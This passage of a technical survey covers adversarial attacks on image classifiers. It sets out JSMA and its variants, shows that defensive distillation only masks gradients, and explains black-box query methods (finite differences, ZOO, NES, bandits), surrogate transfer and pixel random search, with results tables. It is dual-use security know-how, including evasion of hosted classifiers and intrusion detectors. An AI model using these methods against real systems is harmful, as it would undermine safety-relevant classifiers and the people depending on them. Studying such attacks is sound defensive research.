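Computing the saliency map from logits also has drawbacks. Adding the same amount to every logit can change the map, even though it leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the label, unchanged. The map also gives all the non-target classes equal weight. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. The attack would not change that pixel, even though the least likely class may still score too low to overtake the target.

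Carlini and Wagner tested both versions on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, with no limit on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of changes in successful attacks, for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest one:

| | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA on logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
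| JSMA on probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |

Every attack succeeded on all the images, except that JSMA on logits reached the hardest MNIST class only 98% of the time. Papernot and colleagues preferred logits, but probabilities worked better on MNIST, the dataset they used. Logits worked better on CIFAR-10.

Both versions changed far more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's own attack instead starts by allowing every pixel to change. It solves for a small adversarial change, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer find a solution. JSMA selects pixels early and keeps them, the weakness of greedy search that Croce and Hein also criticised.

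### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet with 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, making 270,000 attempts. They allowed each attempt to change at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack changes two pixels per round, so this limit allows 56 rounds, or 112 of the 784 pixels.

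The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, which takes 16 rounds. Each attack took less than a second. Success rates on the three sets differed by at most 0.14 percentage points, so it made little difference whether the network had seen an image during training.

When Papernot and colleagues lowered pixels instead, only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts succeeded, with 3.62% of the pixels changed. They suggest that removing pixels also removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is black background, which an attacker can't make any darker. As printed, their algorithm also starts with every pixel in the search, including those already at 0, so it could waste rounds trying to lower them.

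Attacks seldom had trouble producing an 8, a 9 or a 0, but 1 and 7 were hard targets. As starting points, 1, 7 and 9 were easy and 0, 2 and 8 were hard. This is roughly as expected, since the attack can only add ink and an 8 has more strokes than a 1. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that the hard cases needed more changes to leave the original class, but about the same number after that to reach the target.

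They propose predicting the difficulty from the first saliency map:

$$A(x, t) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of entries with a positive score}}{\text{number of entries}}$$

If only 5% of the entries are positive, $A$ is 0.95 and the attack is likely to be hard. In practice, the measure counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. Averaged over 1,000 images, it gave a similar ranking of digit pairs to the one found by running the attacks.

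### Whether people still see the digit

Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered digits by asking 349 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Recognised as a digit | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels raised to white | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% | not stated | 71% |

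The 14.29% threshold equals 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change in the main experiment. Nearly all the successful attacks therefore produced images that people could still read, although their error rate was about twice that for the originals. In a separate test of the step size, people read the images about as well as the originals when $\theta$ was between −0.7 and 0.7, and slightly worse at −1 and 1.

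Papernot and colleagues describe three groups of 74, 184 and 203 participants, a total of 461, so some people must have taken part more than once. A more important problem is that the study doesn't support their conclusion that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", because it only asked participants which digit they saw. A person can recognise a 3 and still notice thirty white specks around it.

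### The cost of searching pairs

Every round of the published attack scores all the pairs still in the search. With $n$ input values there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in the first round:

| Image | Input values | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 11.3 billion |
| ImageNet at 299×299 | 268,203 | 36.0 billion |

The attacker scores all of these pairs from the same derivatives, without further queries or runs of the network, but the arithmetic alone is still too much for large images. Carlini and Wagner estimated that running JSMA on Inception v3, an ImageNet network with 299×299 inputs, would take $2^{36}$ operations per step. This is about 69 billion, or twice the number in the table, which suggests that they counted each pair in both orders. They report that success "falls off dramatically" without the pair search,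 so they entered JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0%. Their own L0 attack succeeded every time and changed 410 pixels on average for a random target class.

The 0% is thus a convention for an attack Carlini and Wagner couldn't run in full, and it is hard to justify for JSMA on probabilities. That version needs no pair search because the two largest derivatives always form the best pair. The drop in success they saw without pairs probably came from the logit version, where single pixels often fail one of the conditions.

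Even with logits, the attacker doesn't have to score every pair. If pixel $r$ helps the target class more than pixel $q$ does and also hurts the other classes more, replacing $q$ with $r$ improves any valid pair that contains $q$, unless $r$ is already the other member. The best pair can therefore only contain pixels that no pixel outside the pair beats on both counts. Sorting the pixels finds these candidates quickly, and they would normally be only a tiny fraction of the image.

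Computing the derivatives isn't the obstacle either, because the targeted map needs only two gradients per round, however many classes there are. It uses the target's row of the Jacobian and the sum of all the other rows, which the attacker can get as the gradient of the other classes' total score. Sheatsley and colleagues nevertheless list JSMA among the attacks that require the full Jacobian. It is still unknown how well JSMA would do on ImageNet with these shortcuts.

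Sheatsley and colleagues tested a version of JSMA without pairs on MNIST, as one of 576 attacks they built by recombining parts of well-known ones. Of these, 192 limited the number of changed pixels. Their version of JSMA is untargeted and raises or lowers one value at a time. It had to change about 17% of the pixels to bring the network's accuracy below 1%, while the best attack needed 10%. It ranked 30th according to their table and 32nd according to their text. They conclude that the saliency map weakened the attack, because replacing or removing the map almost always helped. The result fits the objection that the map is too strict for single pixels, but it may understate how well the original attack does with pairs.

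### Dropping the target and choosing the direction

The original attack requires the attacker to choose a target class and decide in advance whether to raise or lower pixel values. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted JSMA replaces the target class with the true class and reverses the signs, so it picks the pair of pixels that most lowers the true class's score while raising the others'. It stops when the classifier assigns any wrong label. When the scores are probabilities, the attack changes the two pixels that most reduce the true class's probability, the same quantity that local search measures with its probes.

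In each round, maximal JSMA considers both raising and lowering pixels for every class, then makes the change with the highest score. It records earlier changes so that it doesn't raise a pixel in one round and lower it in the next.

Wiyatno and Xu compared the attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. For the targeted attack they counted only the wrong class that took the fewest rounds. The table shows the average number of changed values when the targeted and non-targeted attacks raised pixels:

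| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Non-targeted, probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Targeted, logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted, logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

All of these attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images. When the attacks used probabilities, the maximal version had a clear advantage only on MNIST. Its main benefit is that it needs only one run and doesn't require choosing a target.

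The targeted attack on logits was by far the worst. The target class has to overtake the true class, which starts with the highest score, but the true class is only one of nine in the sum $b_i$. Lowering the logits of the other eight, which were never going to score highest, counts just as much as lowering the true class's logit. The non-targeted version has a separate factor for the true class's logit, which probably explains why it needed less than half as many changes on MNIST.

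Smaller steps make each changed pixel less conspicuous but change more pixels. On the undistilled MNIST network, maximal JSMA on probabilities changed 14.9 pixels with steps of 1, with an average L2 size of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 per pixel, the L2 size fell to 1.71, but the number of changed pixels rose to 31.5 and the success rate dropped from 100% to 98.2%.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, kept the target class but let the attack choose whether to increase or decrease each value. They needed this flexibility for network traffic records, where an attacker can change only some fields and must follow the network protocol. In one run, their adaptive JSMA disguised network attacks as harmless traffic by changing about four of 123 values on average. Success rates were above 95% on both traffic records and images.

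### Weighting the classes that matter

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem that the logit map treats every competing class alike. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and all the others zero, and the attacker wants the second class to win. The second class only has to overtake the first. Lowering the logits of classes that already have zero probability doesn't help, but the logit map still gives pixels a higher score for doing so.

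Their solution comes from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

This sum weights each competing class by its probability. Weighted JSMA uses it in place of $b_i$ and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. In the example, the first class would count fifty times as much as the third, and the remaining classes wouldn't count at all.

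Taylor JSMA also accounts for how far a pixel can still move. It multiplies both the target's derivative and the weighted sum by $1 - x_i$, the distance to white, so a single pixel's score scales with $(1 - x_i)^2$. A mid-grey pixel can rise half as far as a black one but gets only a quarter of the score if their derivatives are the same.

Combey and colleagues compared the three targeted attacks on correctly classified test images, with at most 56 rounds per attempt:

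| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, average values changed | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, average values changed | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |

Both changes to the map help, and the weighting accounts for most of the gain. The averages probably understate the gain because they cover only successful attacks, and the improved versions also succeed on harder cases.

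The 87.34% for plain JSMA is about ten points below Papernot and colleagues' result with the same limit. Combey and colleagues attribute this gap to a better-trained network. When they attacked a less accurate one, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on the first 1,000 test images. Test accuracy can't fully explain the gap, however, because their better network reached 99.49% and Papernot and colleagues' reached 99.41%. Their training accuracies differed more, at 99.98% and 98.93%. A published success rate for JSMA may therefore depend as much on how long the network was trained as on the attack.

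For untargeted attacks, Combey and colleagues used 1,000 images from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes:

| | Success rate | Average values changed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.6 | 760 |
| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
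| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

The maximal weighted attack came within two values of Carlini and Wagner's and was about 40 times as fast. The nearly fivefold speed-up from weighting the non-targeted attack is less convincing. Combey and colleagues attribute such gains to fewer rounds, but the average number of changes fell by only 15%, which can't account for a factor of five even with the extra rounds that failed attacks use. On MNIST, weighting made the targeted attack only 1.28 times as fast. Some of the difference on GTSRB probably comes from the code, since Combey and colleagues had to write their own version of Wiyatno and Xu's attacks.

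Combey and colleagues also tested the attacks on a traffic-sign classifier through a surrogate, which they trained on labels obtained by querying the classifier. When the Taylor attack on probabilities changed 1% of the values, 50.3% of the images fooled the real classifier. When it changed 5%, all of the images fooled the surrogate and 77.2% fooled the real classifier. The attacker has to keep changing values after the surrogate's label flips, because an image that only just fools the surrogate often doesn't fool the real classifier.

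### The defensive distillation test

The choice between probabilities and logits once made a weak defence, defensive distillation, look strong. This defence trains networks with a softened softmax, which first divides every logit by a "temperature" $T$. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. The defender then sets $T$ back to 1 and deploys the second network.

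During training, the second network learns larger logits to make up for the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With $T$ back at 1, the network assigns almost all the probability to one class. If the logits for cat, dog and ship were 200, 100 and 10, "dog" would have a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use would round the probability of "ship" to zero. The derivatives of these probabilities are similarly small. JSMA on probabilities then squares them, so in 32-bit arithmetic any derivative below about $10^{-23}$ gives a score of zero, and the attacker finds no pair of pixels worth changing.

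Papernot and several of his co-authors on JSMA also proposed this defence. They reported that raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Their original JSMA paper had recommended using logits because the derivatives of probabilities were unreliable. Carlini and Wagner asked them about the MNIST test and confirmed that they had used probabilities instead.

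Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions on networks distilled at $T = 100$, with no limit on the number of rounds. These are some of the success rates:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising, probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Targeted, lowering, probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Maximal, probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Targeted, raising, logits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
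| Targeted, lowering, logits | 98.7% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Maximal, logits | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |

Attacks using probabilities succeeded on at most 5.0% of the images, while those using logits succeeded on at least 95.6%. Distillation is thus a case of gradient masking. The few successful attacks using probabilities changed only two to four values on average. The network was probably unsure about these images, so the derivatives hadn't vanished and changing one or two pairs of values was enough.

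The result contradicts Carlini and Wagner, who report that all earlier attacks fail on distilled networks, including JSMA on logits. They argue that larger logits magnify the influence of unlikely classes, so the attack does not make useful changes. But if distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, it would also multiply $a_i$ and $b_i$ by 100 for every pixel. The scores would grow by a factor of 10,000 but keep their signs and order, so the attacker would choose the same pixels. A distilled network isn't just a scaled copy of the original, so it could still resist for some other reason. But Carlini and Wagner give no success rates for JSMA on logits against distilled networks, so Wiyatno and Xu's measurements on three datasets are better evidence. On MNIST, the targeted attack on logits even needed fewer changes at $T = 100$ (37.1) than at $T = 1$ (52.0).

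An attacker doesn't need to give up on probabilities either. The derivative of the target's log-probability ranks pixels in the same order as the derivative of the probability itself, and Combey and colleagues' formula computes it from the logits without the vanishing factor. For a network that is almost certain of the true class $y$, it comes down to

$$\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_i},$$

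which stays large however confident the network is. Distillation therefore stops JSMA on probabilities only because of rounding. Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack, which also works on logits, gives an idea of how little real protection it adds. For a random target class, the attack had to change 19 pixels instead of 16 on MNIST and 15 instead of 13 on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded every time.

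## Estimating derivatives from queries

An attacker with score-based access can't compute derivatives from the network's weights but can estimate them by changing one input value slightly, querying the classifier again and seeing how much each score changes. These estimates are accurate enough for most attacks, but getting all of them takes many queries, since even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values.

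### Finite differences

The simplest estimate is the forward difference. For the score of class $j$ and input value $i$,

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f_j(x + h e_i) - f_j(x)}{h},$$

where $h$ is the step size and $e_i$ is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The symmetric difference takes a step in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f_j(x + h e_i) - f_j(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

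Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.2400, which rises to 0.2424 when one pixel is brightened by $h = 0.01$ and falls to 0.2378 when it is darkened by the same amount. The forward difference is 0.24 and the symmetric difference is 0.23. They differ because the probability doesn't change linearly with brightness. The forward difference is off by about $h/2$ times the second derivative. This error cancels in the symmetric difference, leaving an error proportional to $h^2$. The symmetric difference takes two queries per value instead of one.

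Both errors shrink with $h$, but very small steps run into rounding. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, all three queries in the example return 0.24 and the estimate is zero. In general, if each returned score can be off by $r$, the forward difference can be off by $2r/h$, which grows as $h$ shrinks. The sum of the two errors is smallest at

$$h = 2\sqrt{r / |f''|}.$$

In the example the second derivative is 2. With probabilities rounded to four decimals, $r$ is 0.00005, so the best step is 0.01 and the error is at most about 0.02.

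Inputs are also rounded, because an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per channel. The smallest possible step is therefore 1/255, or about 0.004. An attacker who uploads such files can't use a step of 0.0001, because the file wouldn't change. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tune the step size for each attack for this reason.

### The saliency map attack without the weights

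In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out that finite differences can replace exact derivatives in any white-box attack that needs them. For JSMA this works out better than one might expect, because each query returns the scores of all the classes. Raising one input value and querying once gives that value's derivative for every class, which is a whole column of the Jacobian. The number of classes makes no difference to the cost. With forward differences, each step of the attack takes one query per input value and one for the current image:

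| Image | Input values | Queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 785 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,073 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 150,529 |
| ImageNet at 299×299 | 268,203 | 268,204 |

A successful attack on MNIST would take about 12,560 queries at the average of 16 steps, and a failed attempt that ran for all 56 steps would take 43,960. In Combey and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, plain JSMA changed about 46 values per success, or 23 steps, which would take roughly 70,700 queries.

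If the service returns logits, the attacker can run the attack in its original form. Probabilities aren't enough to recover the logits, because the logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus a quantity that the attacker can't determine, which is the same for every class but varies from image to image. An attacker who gets only probabilities has to use the version on probabilities, which picks the two values with the largest estimated rise in the target's probability.

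This is very similar to targeted local search, which also probes pixels one at a time and keeps those that raise the target class's probability most. Local search needs fewer queries because it probes only a sample of the pixels, or those near the last changes.

A small finite-difference step is hard to justify for JSMA on MNIST. The attack turns its chosen pixels white, so an attacker who uses one query per pixel could submit the image with that pixel already white. This takes the same number of queries but measures the effect of the real change instead of extrapolating from a tiny one, and the larger difference in scores is less likely to be lost to rounding. It would also reveal large effects that a small derivative hides, as in the AND network of Papernot and colleagues. The small step is still useful for comparing directions, because the derivative's sign indicates the effect of both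 brightening and darkening a pixel, while the full-size change measures only brightening.

### ZOO: a few values at a time

"Zeroth order optimisation", which gives ZOO its name, means optimisation using only a function's values. Chen and colleagues took Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which looks for a small change that is spread over the image, and replaced its gradient with symmetric differences at $h = 0.0001$. For untargeted attacks, the part of the loss that measures progress is

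$$\max\left\{\log F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} \log F_j(x),\; 0\right\}.$$

Chen and colleagues consider the logarithms essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. The logarithms also let an attacker who sees only probabilities compute the exact logit margin, because subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the unknown term common to all classes. This works as long as the service doesn't round the small probabilities to zero.

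Estimating the full gradient for Inception v3 would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead picks 128 input values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries, updates only those values and then picks another 128. On ImageNet it also searches over a coarse 32×32 colour pattern and enlarges it to 299×299, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. For difficult images, the pattern grows to 64×64 and then 128×128, and the attacker samples more often from regions they have already changed a lot.

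On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded in every untargeted attack and in 98.9% and 96.8% of targeted attacks, respectively. Its untargeted changes were 1% and 11% larger in L2 norm than the white-box attack's. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's.

Chen and colleagues report running times, but query counts can be calculated from their settings. A full run of 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 takes 256,000 queries, and they allowed up to nine runs per image to balance the two parts of the loss. On Inception v3, 1,500 iterations take 384,000 queries. They say this requires fewer derivatives than the image has values, which is correct for the 192,000 derivatives estimated, but the number of queries is larger than the number of values. In their hardest example, which made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano,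 the attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

### Natural evolution strategies: random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change every input value at once. The attacker draws $n$ random images $u_k$ from a normal distribution, adds a small multiple $\sigma$ of each one to the current image, subtracts the same multiple, and compares the two results:

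$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[F_t(x + \sigma u_k) - F_t(x - \sigma u_k)\right] u_k$$

A direction gets a positive weight if it raises the target's probability $F_t$ and a negative weight if it lowers it. With 50 directions, the estimate $\hat{g}$ requires 100 queries, whatever the size of the image. The attacker then takes a PGD step along the sign of $\hat{g}$.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports these results for targeted attacks on Inception v3, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05:

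| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last case there is no score to differentiate, so the attack estimates one. It starts from an image of the target class, queries the classifier on copies with random noise added, and uses the share of copies that keep the target label as a proxy for the target class's probability. Each estimate takes many queries, which accounts for most of the queries the attack needs.

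PGD can work with a poor gradient estimate, such as one from 50 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues gave a random 20% of the gradient's signs their correct values and chose the rest by coin toss. A single step of 0.05 with these signs made the network misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. This works because the correct signs all increase the loss, while the effects of the random ones largely cancel.

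A few-pixel attack is less tolerant of such errors, because it has to identify the few values that matter most. The random error in each entry of $\hat{g}$ has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the length of the whole gradient, or 14% of that length for 50 directions. Among the 150,528 entries of an ImageNet gradient, the largest error would be nearly five standard deviations, or about 70% of the gradient's length. A value would therefore stand out from the noise only if it made up most of the gradient by itself. To detect a value with 5% of the gradient's length, the attacker would need around 10,000 directions.

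Ilyas and colleagues considered using compressive sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, to find the gradient's large entries with fewer queries. This would require most entries to be close to zero, and they concluded that loss gradients don't have that structure. NES and similar methods therefore work well for finding changes spread over an image but poorly for choosing single pixels.

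### Bandit priors: using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. In practice, the attacker knows that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The cosine similarity of successive gradients was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The attacker also knows that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, and can therefore divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour channel. Tiles of 5×5 pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of 25.

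Their attack uses bandit optimisation, a family of methods for choosing repeatedly when one learns only the result of the choice made. It keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. In every round the attacker draws a random direction $u$, tries the guess with a little of $u$ added and with a little subtracted, and moves it towards the version that raises the loss more:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L(x + h(v + \delta u)) - L(x + h(v - \delta u))}{\delta h}\,u$$

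The image then takes a small step along $v$, and the guess carries over to the next round. Each round needs only two queries. (The paper's pseudocode has the two losses the other way round, which would push the guess in the wrong direction.)

Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries for each:

| | Failures, L-infinity | Queries, L-infinity | Failures, L2 | Queries, L2 |
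|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, previous gradient only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, which makes NES look more efficient because it failed on more of the hard images. If every failure used all 10,000 queries, the L-infinity averages would be about 3,570 for NES and 1,530 for the full bandit attack.

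All the pixels in a tile share one estimate, so the estimates can't be used to choose between pixels in the same tile. They might still help an attacker who can change only a few pixels decide where to start searching, because the pixels where such attacks succeed cluster together.

### Where the estimators stand in 2026

NES is still in use as a baseline, but newer methods need far fewer queries for untargeted attacks. Roith and colleagues ran it on Inception v3 in September 2026 with a coarse pattern of the kind ZOO uses. The table sets it beside their consensus-based method and the result they list for Square Attack, a random search that estimates no derivatives. All three attacks had an L-infinity limit of 0.05:

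| | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,072 |
| Consensus-based | 1.5% | 417 | 120 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

NES failed much less often here than in Ilyas and colleagues' test, probably in large part because the coarse pattern leaves fewer unknowns.

The order changes for targeted attacks. NES failed on 1.7% of images and needed 10,164 queries on average, while consensus-based optimisation failed on 3.5% and needed 14,478. CMA-ES did best, with no failures and an average of 6,662 queries, though Roith and colleagues took those figures from an earlier study. An estimated gradient may be more useful when the attack has to move the image far in one particular direction, but Roith and colleagues do not fully explain the change. These results do not extend to single-pixel attacks, where NES did poorly in their tests.

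Such small steps could also be a problem outside the laboratory. Roith and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.001$ for NES, which is about a quarter of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file. If the attacker had to save each query as such a file, rounding would erase the change to about 95% of the values.

### Training a surrogate from queried labels

The other way to get derivatives is to build a model that has them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate using only the labels that the attacked classifier returned. The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, queries their labels and trains a first surrogate on them. Images with random noise made poor additional training data, so each round instead adds a new version of every image $x$:

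$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial F_{\tilde{y}}(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the surrogate, $\tilde{y}$ is the label that the attacked classifier gave to $x$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The step moves $x$ in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the new image's label gives information about where the attacked classifier's boundaries are. The attacker queries the new labels, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its boundaries are similar to those of the attacked classifier.

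The set doubles in every round, so $n$ starting images and $\rho$ rounds take $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries. With 100 images and six rounds, that is 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) slows this growth by letting the set double for only $\sigma$ rounds and then adding a fixed number $\kappa$ of new images per round, for a total of

$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma).$$

With three rounds of doubling and then 400 images a round, the same six rounds take 2,000 queries. Either total is well below the 12,560 queries needed for one query-based saliency map attack on MNIST, and the attacker makes these queries only once. Each new image then needs one query, to check whether it works.

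A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images that Papernot and colleagues made this way. With simpler surrogates, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. Chen and colleagues had much less success with surrogates, even though theirs had the same architecture as the attacked network. When they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the surrogate, only 26.7% of targeted attempts on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10 also succeeded against the attacked network. Untargeted FGSM succeeded more often, at 40.6% and 76.1%, but it used a step of 0.4, or 40% of the full range of pixel values.

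### Why few-pixel changes transfer poorly

Some of a surrogate's derivatives are wrong. Many of these errors cancel over thousands of small changes, as in the experiment with 20% of the signs, but they average out much less over twenty large ones. The attacker also picks those twenty pixels because they look exceptional on the surrogate, and some will be exceptional only there. Moving a working pixel by one position often makes the attack fail even on the same network, so it isn't surprising that the attack often fails on a different one.

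Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well attacks made with one ImageNet classifier work on others. They made adversarial images with a ResNet-50, changing roughly 10% of the pixels, and tested them on five other convolutional networks and five transformers. Attacks that followed the ResNet's gradients fooled it on at least 99.95% of images, but the best of them fooled the other convolutional networks on an average of 20.27% of images and the transformers on an average of 6.93%.

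Generator-based attacks transfer better. They train a separate network on many images to choose which pixels to change and how, so the changes depend less on quirks of the surrogate on one image. The training loss includes a penalty for changing many pixels, and Song and Jung adjust its weight after every pass through the data to bring the share of changed pixels towards 10%. With this adjustment, the best generator fooled convolutional networks on an average of 42.09% of images and transformers on 13.45%. Results varied widely among the convolutional networks, from 73.75% on Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the surrogate, to 13.52% on Inception v3.

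The 10% figure is an average over images. When Song and Jung counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 10% of that image's pixels, the success rate over all ten networks was 15.72% for the best generator and 13.60% for the best gradient-based attack. This limit still allows changes to about 5,000 pixels in a 224×224 image, a hundred times the 50-pixel budget common in query-based attacks. The generators could change each value by at most 10 of 255 levels, so the two settings aren't directly comparable, but there is little reason to expect attacks that change only 50 pixels to transfer better.

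Combey and colleagues' traffic-sign attack had a more encouraging result, with half of its images fooling the real classifier after changes to only 1% of their values. Their surrogate had learned from that classifier's labels, whereas Song and Jung's attacks used no feedback from the networks they tested. The traffic-sign task also had 43 classes instead of 1,000. An attacker who already has a surrogate loses little by trying it first, because testing each image made with it takes one query. The attacker can then use the remaining queries on the images that didn't transfer.

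## Random search over sets of pixels and blocks

In random search, an attacker changes the image at random, queries the classifier and keeps the change if it helps. This is still possible when too few adversarial images transfer from a surrogate model and estimating thousands of derivatives would take too many queries. Croce and colleagues trace the method to a 1963 paper by Rastrigin. It has produced some of the most effective few-pixel attacks.

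### Proposals and acceptance

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, treats every few-pixel attack as a search with two parts. The proposal suggests a change to the current set of pixels and colours, and the acceptance rule decides whether to keep it. In random search the proposal is random and the rule is strict. With $L$ for the loss, usually the margin, and $\delta$ for the proposed change,

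$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + \delta & \text{if } L(x + \delta) < L(x) \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the margin is 0.30. The attacker discards a first proposal that raises it to 0.34, then keeps a second that lowers it to 0.22 and continues from there. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the standard score-based attack repeats this loop until the margin drops below zero or the queries run out. Local search and JSMA instead accept every proposal.

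### Why it matters to keep only improvements

The same paper uses a simple additive model to show how much the acceptance rule contributes. An image has $N$ pixels, of which a set $H$ of $\gamma$ pixels is helpful. Changing a helpful pixel to its best colour lowers the margin by a fixed amount $a$, and changing any other pixel does nothing. The attacker changes a set $S$ of $k$ pixels, so the margin is

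$$m(S) = m_0 - a\,|S \cap H|,$$

and the label changes once $S$ contains $r$ helpful pixels. The paper's example has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, a budget of 20 and a requirement of 10.

An attacker who picks pixels blindly and accepts every step learns nothing from earlier queries. A random set of 20 pixels contains about one helpful pixel on average, and it needs ten. The chance of that is at most

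$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 70 million. The first factor counts the ways to choose ten of the 20 pixels. The second treats the ten as independent draws, which makes it about 2.5 times the chance that any particular ten are all helpful. The product also counts some sets more than once. The exact chance is about one in 250 million.

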